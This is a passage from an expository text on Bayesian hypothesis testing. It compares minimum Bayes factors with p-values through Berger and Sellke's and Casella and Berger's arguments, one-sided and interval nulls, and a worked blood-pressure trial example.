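Pratt says that a small lower bound is "almost useless", since the true value may be far above it, and finds the same point throughout Edwards, Lindman and Savage's article. This is a little harsh, because a small bound does show that the data could be strong evidence for someone with a suitable prior, even though it can't show that they are strong evidence for any particular reader. A result with p = 0.05, by contrast, can't be strong evidence for anyone who accepts a centred normal prior.

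What would show this? Pratt's answer is that one needs a lower limit on the prior density near the estimate. The marginal likelihood of H1 adds up contributions from every effect size, so it must be at least as large as the contribution from effects that fit the data well. Let c be the smallest density of g, per standard error, within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. About 95% of the area under the likelihood lies in that range, so

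BF01 ≤ φ(z) / (0.95 × c)

where φ is the standard normal density.

For the large study with p = 0.001, the estimate is 0.033 and the range runs from about 0.013 to 0.053. Suppose a reader gives every interval of width 0.01 in that range a probability of at least 2%. Then c = 0.02, and BF01 is at most 0.00178/0.019, or about 1/10.7, so the evidence is at least 10 to 1 against H0. This requires only 8% of the prior to be in the range, and the other 92% can be anywhere.

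This useful result seems less well known than it deserves to be. However, it requires a judgment about how plausible effects near the estimate were, which the minimum Bayes factor was supposed to make unnecessary. Berger and Sellke accept that upper limits of this kind need subjective input about g.

### Excluding the extreme priors

Narrowing the class to exclude absurd priors is a natural response, but the minimum in each class still comes from one of its most extreme members, by the averaging argument used earlier. Examples are a prior concentrated on two points and a uniform distribution with sharp edges. Requiring symmetry, then a single peak, then a normal shape moves the bound at p = 0.05 from 1/6.8 to 1/2.1.

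Removing odd shapes also does not stop the implied prior from depending on the data. That requires a minimum width, as in the earlier bounds that respond to sample size. Suppose centred normal priors must have a standard deviation of at least 0.1. With 100 observations and z = 1.96, the bound does not change, because the standard deviation least favourable to H0 is 0.17. With 10,000 observations and the same z, the bound becomes 1.5, in favour of H0. With a minimum of 0.05 instead, it is 0.80, slightly against H0.

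In the large study, the bound is the Bayes factor for the narrowest prior the class allows. Two analysts who disagree about whether the minimum should be 0.05 or 0.1 are in effect disagreeing about which prior to use.

*Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* tries to answer the objection. It adopts James Berger and Luis Pericchi's principle that a statistical procedure is reasonable if a sensible prior generates it. The bound over all priors clearly fails this test. The paper instead uses a "least favorable" prior that is a proper distribution and not a point mass. For a normal mean, this is the unit-information prior, which has a standard deviation of 1 in the running example, whatever the sample size.

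A person could hold this prior before the study, so its Bayes factor could measure the evidence for that person. The paper can therefore argue that a small value is a legitimate reason to reject H0, an argument that does not work for an ordinary minimum Bayes factor. But this Bayes factor no longer limits how strong the evidence against H0 can be under other priors. At z = 1.96, it is 1.5 in favour of H0 with 100 observations and 14.7 in favour with 10,000, while a reader with the right narrower prior for each sample size gets 2.1 against H0 in both cases.

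The name is also slightly misleading, because the prior is not the least favourable to H0 even among those that a single imaginary observation can produce. With 100 observations, placing the method's imaginary observation at the estimate instead of the null value would lower the Bayes factor by a trivial amount, from 1.50 to 1.47.

The paper also compares this prior with the standard intrinsic prior, which is √2 times as wide. In large samples, the Bayes factors at a given p-value differ by the same factor, and with 100 observations they are 1.5 and 2.1. Both priors are sensible defaults, and a difference of 40% would rarely change anyone's mind. The more important disagreement is between people who use either prior and readers who expect much smaller effects, and no default prior can resolve it.

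### Reporting a range of priors

Berger and Sellke conclude that statisticians who want to test a point null have to accept subjective Bayesian analysis in some form. Following James Dickey, they recommend publishing the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors. For normal priors, this could be a contour graph with the prior's mean and variance as its axes, where each reader finds the point that matches their own opinion. In his comment on the article, Dickey adds that the range should reflect uncertainties that are meaningful in the field.

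For the blood-pressure trial, a small version of such a graph looks like this:

| Centre of the prior | SD 2 mmHg | SD 4 mmHg | SD 8 mmHg | SD 20 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mmHg | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| 4 mmHg benefit | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| 8 mmHg benefit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.50 |

The evidence against "no effect" is 4.8 to 1 for a cardiologist who expected a benefit of about 4 mmHg, give or take 2, and about 2 to 1 for someone with no particular expectation. The prior's centre hardly matters once the standard deviation is 8 mmHg or more. No entry in the table comes close to the bound over all priors, 6.8 to 1, although a narrower prior in the middle row would come close to it.

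Berger and Sellke think that the shape of the prior usually matters less than its centre and width, so a table of normal priors should be enough for most readers. They expect Cauchy priors to give substantially different answers only when the data are very extreme.

Readers learn much more from the table than from "at most 2.1 to 1", but the author can also mislead them by choosing what to include. Adding a column for 60 mmHg would add Bayes factors above 4 in favour of H0, and leaving out the middle row would hide the strongest evidence against H0. Dickey's advice to choose a range suited to the field helps if the author explains the choice.

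Etz recommends a simpler routine of picking the most reasonable prior for the problem and then checking how far the conclusion depends on it. Berger and Sellke mention a formal version that James Berger had developed with Mark Berliner, which considers every prior close to a chosen one. Suppose a reader chooses a centred normal with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg for the blood-pressure trial but is only 90% happy with it, and lets the other 10% of the prior be anything. The evidence against H0 is then a weighted average. The chosen prior contributes 0.9 × 2.08 and the unknown part contributes 0.1 times something between 0 and 6.8, so the total is between 1.9 and 2.6 to 1.

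If the same trial had given p = 0.001, the chosen prior would contribute 0.9 × 34 and the unknown part 0.1 times something between 0 and 224. The evidence would then be between 31 and 53 to 1. The upper end still uses the extreme prior, with the whole 10% exactly on the estimate, but that prior has only a tenth of the weight. The lower end guarantees that the evidence is strong, which the minimum Bayes factor cannot do, but the reader had to choose a prior to get this guarantee.

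## How much depends on testing an exact null value

Some critics object to extreme priors under the alternative, but others think the extreme assumption is in the null hypothesis. In the blood-pressure trial, the test assigns a lump of prior probability, often one half, to an effect of exactly 0 mmHg, but no lump to an effect of exactly 0.1 mmHg. Casella and Berger argued in 1987 that this lump causes the gap between p-values and minimum Bayes factors, and they proved that the gap can disappear in tests without it.

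### The one-sided result

Their null hypothesis, H0, is that the drug does not lower blood pressure, so the true reduction is zero or negative. The prior is a smooth curve over harms and benefits, and the posterior probability of H0 is the area under the posterior curve on the harmful side of zero.

Suppose the prior is normal, with its centre at zero and relative variance v, and let δ be the true reduction in standard errors. Completing the square, as in the earlier derivation of the marginal likelihood, shows that the posterior distribution of δ is normal with mean vz/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v). Zero is therefore z × √(v/(1 + v)) posterior standard deviations below the mean, and

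Pr(H0 | z) = Φ(−z × √(v/(1 + v)))

The square root is always below 1, so this probability is above Φ(−z), the one-sided p-value, and falls towards it as v grows. For z = 1.96 the limit is 0.025. The next table compares this test with the test of an exact null that has a prior probability of one half.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability that the drug does not lower pressure | Probability that the effect is exactly zero |
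|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg | 8.3% | 35% |
| 4 mmHg | 4.0% | 32% |
| 20 mmHg | 2.6% | 60% |
| 60 mmHg | 2.5% | 82% |

A very wide prior brings the first probability down to the one-sided p-value and pushes the second towards 1.

Casella and Berger prove that 2.5% is also the minimum over all symmetric, single-peaked priors, as in Greenland and Poole's bound on the probability of a wrong sign. For the exact null, the corresponding minimum is 29%, or 32% over centred normal priors. If the prior only has to be symmetric, the one-sided probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. A prior with half its mass on a 3.92 mmHg reduction and half on an equal increase gives 0.05%, and moving the two points further apart lowers it further. For the exact null, no symmetric prior gives less than 22.7%.

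The proof for single-peaked priors requires a symmetric sampling distribution in which larger estimates always favour larger effects, such as the normal but not the Cauchy. For a single Cauchy observation of 10, the one-sided p-value is 0.032 and the minimum is 0.020, so some ordinary prior in the class gives exactly the p-value.

For normal data, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis equals the p-value only when the prior is infinitely wide. James Dickey, commenting on the article, took this as support for Berger and Sellke, because any realistic prior gives a higher probability. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) cites later work that extends the agreement between the two quantities to one-sided tests in large samples with uninformative priors.

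A one-sided alternative does not by itself make the probability of H0 as low as the p-value. If H0 is still that the effect is exactly zero, H1 is that the drug lowers pressure, and the prior odds are even, H0 has a probability of at least 21% when the one-sided p-value is 0.05.

### Direction and existence

These calculations differ because a test of direction is used to judge whether the drug lowers or raises blood pressure, assuming that it does one or the other, while a test of existence is used to judge whether it has any effect.

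*History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* describes (1 − p)/p, where p is a one-sided p-value, as an approximate Bayes factor for direction. For the trial this is 0.975/0.025, or 39 to 1 in favour of a benefit over a harm, but the evidence for an effect over no effect is at most 2.1 to 1 under a normal prior centred on no effect. Jeffreys accepted the calculation for direction as estimation, "provided that there is no question whether the difference is zero".

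One person can hold both conclusions. Suppose a cardiologist gives "no effect" a probability of one half and spreads the rest over a normal prior with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. After the trial, the probabilities are 65% for a benefit, 32% for no effect and 3% for a harm. The trial has almost ruled out harm but left "no effect" quite plausible, because the estimate of 3.92 mmHg is much closer to zero than to the harmful effects that are likely under the prior.

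C. N. Morris's example of three election polls shows how much the choice of question matters. The candidate needs to know whether support is above or below one half, so Morris used the realistic prior from the earlier comparison, which puts no lump of probability on exactly even support. In their reply, Berger and Sellke kept the numbers but changed the example to a comparison of two new treatments, with a prior probability of one half that neither works.

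| Result | One-sided p-value | Probability of support below one half | Probability that the treatments are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 20% | 44% |
| 115 of 200 | 0.020 | 4.7% | 30% |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.021 | 2.4% | 39% |

For the largest poll, the one-sided p-value is a good answer to the candidate's question but a very bad answer to the question about treatments. For the poll of 20, it is about ten times too small even as an answer to the candidate's question. Morris concluded that p-values work well for judging the direction of an effect only when the study has good power against effects of a realistic size.

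Berger and Sellke thought the one-sided result was another reason to abandon p-values. If a p-value of 0.02 can correspond to a 2% posterior probability of the null in one problem and 39% in another, readers need a different conversion for each problem. Casella and Berger replied that they had never meant to convert one measure into the other, only to show that p-values do not always overstate the evidence.

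### Is the lump a bias towards the null?

Casella and Berger also show that, in a one-sided test, putting all of H0's prior probability on exactly zero favours H0 as much as any prior can. Suppose two cardiologists each give a probability of one half to a benefit and agree about its likely size (the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg). The first spreads the other half over harmful effects in the same way, and after the trial gives a 4% probability that the drug does not lower pressure. The second puts the other half on exactly zero and ends up with 20%. Their results differ only because they made different assumptions about what a useless drug would do. Zero is the value in H0 closest to the estimate, so it fits the trial better than any harmful effect.

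The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Souvenir From the NISS Stat Debate for Users of Bayes Factors* (2020) that the common claim that p-values exaggerate the evidence presupposes a lump of prior probability on H0. If an analyst gives H0 a high prior probability, its posterior probability will naturally be higher than the p-value, but the difference comes from the prior and is "not evidence in the data". Mayo adds that James Berger recommends these Bayes factors only for nulls that people have grounds to believe, although others promote them as general replacements for p-values. She also quotes Casella and Roger Berger, who would be surprised if most researchers gave a typical null even a 10% probability.

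Mayo also recommends checking how often a Bayes factor would miss a real effect. If the drug in the blood-pressure trial truly lowered pressure by 4 mmHg, or two standard errors, the unit-information Bayes factor would favour "no effect" in 56% of such trials. This is a serious warning about default Bayes factors, but it does not apply to the usual minimum Bayes factors, which never favour the null.

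The criticism is right about posterior probabilities, because the comparison between 32% and a p-value of 0.05 depends on starting H0 at 50%. If H0 starts at 10%, the most favourable centred normal prior lowers it to 5%, the same as the p-value. But the trial has still only halved the probability, and the Bayes factor is 1/2.1 for both starting points. Berger and Sellke reply similarly that they might have caused less controversy by presenting Bayes factors as averaged likelihood ratios, without any prior probability for H0.

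The Bayes factor does not require a lump of prior probability at the null value. Under a smooth normal prior with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, the probability that the drug changes pressure by less than 1 mmHg in either direction is 19.7% before the trial and 10.6% after it. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a Bayes factor of 0.48, the same to two decimal places as for an exact null with this prior. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) uses the same method and explains that the result approaches the exact-null Bayes factor as the interval shrinks.

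So someone who finds the lump absurd can still accept that the trial is weak evidence against a negligible effect, but may reject the choice of question. If nobody had a reason to single out effects near zero, the 4% probability that the drug does not lower pressure is probably more useful.

### Small intervals around the null value

Berger and Sellke agree that exact nulls are rarely realistic and treat them as approximations to small intervals. Their Theorem 9 gives a condition under which the bound is unchanged. Let H0 be that the effect is within b of the null value, and H1 that it is further away. Allow any symmetric prior inside the interval and any symmetric prior outside it. If

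|z| − b/(standard error) ≥ 1

then the minimum Bayes factor is exactly the same as for the point null. The condition means that the estimate is at least one standard error beyond the edge of the interval.

This is because the minimum now uses the prior inside the interval that makes H0 fit worst. More than one standard error from its peak, the normal curve is convex (it bends upwards). In that region, the average likelihood of two effects equally far on either side of zero is at least as high as the likelihood at zero. Spreading the prior inside the interval therefore cannot make H0 fit worse, so the worst prior puts all its weight on zero. The best prior for H1 still has its two points near ±3.92 mmHg, outside the interval.

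In the blood-pressure trial, the condition holds for b up to 1.92 mmHg. Over that range, the minimum Bayes factor is 1/3.4, so with even prior odds H0 has a posterior probability of at least 22.7%. The p-value changes, however, because for an interval null it is the largest probability, under any effect in the interval, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

| Null hypothesis | p-value | Lowest probability of H0 |
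|---|---|---|
| exactly 0 mmHg | 0.050 | 22.7% |
| within 0.5 mmHg | 0.057 | 22.7% |
| within 1 mmHg | 0.079 | 22.7% |
| within 1.92 mmHg | 0.160 | 22.7% |

The gap is nearly as large for a narrow interval as for an exact null, so replacing "no effect" with "a negligible effect" does not remove it. Most of the gap disappears when the interval is wide. Berger and Sellke acknowledge this in their reply and describe a continuum from exact nulls to intervals so wide that the test resembles a one-sided test.

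How well a point null approximates a small interval depends on the interval's width relative to the standard error. An interval of 0.5 mmHg on either side of zero extends a quarter of a standard error each way in this trial, but 2.5 standard errors in a trial with 100 times as many patients. In the larger trial, a z-value of 1.96 would mean an estimate of 0.39 mmHg, which is inside the interval and so would not be evidence against a negligible effect. Berger and Sellke also warn that the point approximation can fail in very large samples.

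*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that evidence for an exact null is not evidence that an effect is negligible. Suppose a small trial estimates an effect of zero with a standard error of 6 mmHg. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg gives a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favour of "no effect", but the 95% confidence interval still includes reductions of more than 11 mmHg.

### Exact results and tail results

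The gap also arises because the p-value includes results more extreme than the one observed. Berger and Sellke illustrate this with a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light when it sticks. If a heavy object would cast doubt on H0, a stuck reading is stronger evidence against H0 than a true reading of 100, because the object could weigh much more. Using a p-value amounts to treating every reading as stuck, even when the scale is working.

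The earlier comparison between the exact result, z = 1.96, and the vague report that z was at least 1.96 in either direction also works with a prior fixed in advance. Under a centred normal prior, the vague report has probability 2Φ(−1.96/√(1 + v)), and dividing 0.05 by this gives its Bayes factor:

| Standard deviation of g | BF01 for "z = 1.96" | BF01 for "z at least 1.96" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mmHg | 1/2.1 | 1/7.6 |
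| 20 mmHg | 1.5 | 1/17 |
| 60 mmHg | 4.4 | 1/19 |

As the prior widens, the Bayes factor for the vague report falls towards its minimum, the p-value. The exact result gives much weaker evidence because a z-value of 1.96 is the weakest result consistent with the vague report. With the 4 mmHg prior, half of the significant z-values under H1 would be above 2.9.

Jeffreys objected that using a p-value means rejecting a hypothesis because it "has not predicted something that has not happened". Casella and Berger dislike placing a lump of prior probability on the exact null value, but they too are troubled by replacing the observed result with the tail of results at least as extreme, and say that doing so has no firm frequentist justification.

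Tail areas cannot fully explain the gap. The one-sided calculation uses the exact value z = 1.96, and its result is still very close to 2.5% when the prior is wide. In that case, the tail area is the part of the posterior curve on the harmful side of zero, so it can be read as an answer about the effect's direction, but not about whether the effect exists. The gap depends both on singling out an effect near zero and on using the exact result. James Berger's 2003 comparison of Fisher's, Jeffreys's and Neyman's approaches also attributed the numerical disagreement mainly to tests of precise hypotheses.

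### When the bound and the p-value agree

In Berger and Sellke's Cauchy example, the p-value and the single-peaked bound converge, but they did not take this as support for either. The example matters in practice because two normal observations with an unknown variance give a Cauchy likelihood under a standard vague prior for the variance. The next table shows their figures for a single observation and adds results for a prior fixed in advance, uniform from −20 to 20.

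| Observation | p-value | Single-peaked bound | BF01 with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| 63.7 | 0.01 | 0.0115 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 | 0.99 |

An observation of 200 is an extreme outlier whether the true value is 0 or 20, so it does little to distinguish between them. The bound stays small only because its prior widens to cover each new observation.

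Berger and Sellke slightly overstate the result when they say that the evidence vanishes in this way under any fixed prior. With a standard Cauchy prior, whose tails are as heavy as those of the data, the Bayes factor levels off at 1/2 instead of returning to 1. The evidence is still never stronger than 2 to 1, however small the p-value.

### Questions with a near-exact null

An exact null makes most sense when a theory predicts a particular value, or when there is a real possibility of no effect. Berger and Sellke mention extra-sensory perception as a rare case in which the effect might be exactly zero. They also give a more ordinary example, vitamin C as a treatment for colds. Most people doubt that it does harm but think it may well do nothing, so a prior that spreads the probability of "no benefit" evenly over harmful effects would misrepresent their beliefs. The same applies to screening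 new compounds, most of which don't work. David Hinkley adds the case of checking whether a statistical model fits, where the null often has a high prior probability and the alternative is vague.

Even a well-supported theory does not settle which test to use. In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. It was reasonable to put a lump of prior probability on the speed of light, but Mayo points out that the physicists wanted to know what had caused the anomaly. They eventually found a loose fibre-optic cable and a clock that ran too fast. A comparison between relativity and a different neutrino speed would have omitted this explanation. A p-value would not have identified it either, although it could show that chance was an unlikely cause.

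Casella and Berger think most experimenters want to show that a new treatment is better, not just different. In many such problems, Casella and Berger would report a confidence interval instead of testing. Berger and Sellke reply, "only halfheartedly" by their own account, that people who ask which treatment is better usually want to know by how much. On this argument, the problem is one of estimation or decision, and tests are mainly useful for precise nulls.

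If the blood-pressure drug is the tenth member of a class whose other members all work, almost nobody believes that its effect is zero, and the estimate of 3.92 mmHg with its interval is more useful than a test of "no effect". If the drug is a herbal extract with no known mechanism, "no effect" is a serious possibility, and the maximum Bayes factor of 2.1 to 1 against it under a centred normal prior is a good reason to run another trial before prescribing the extract.
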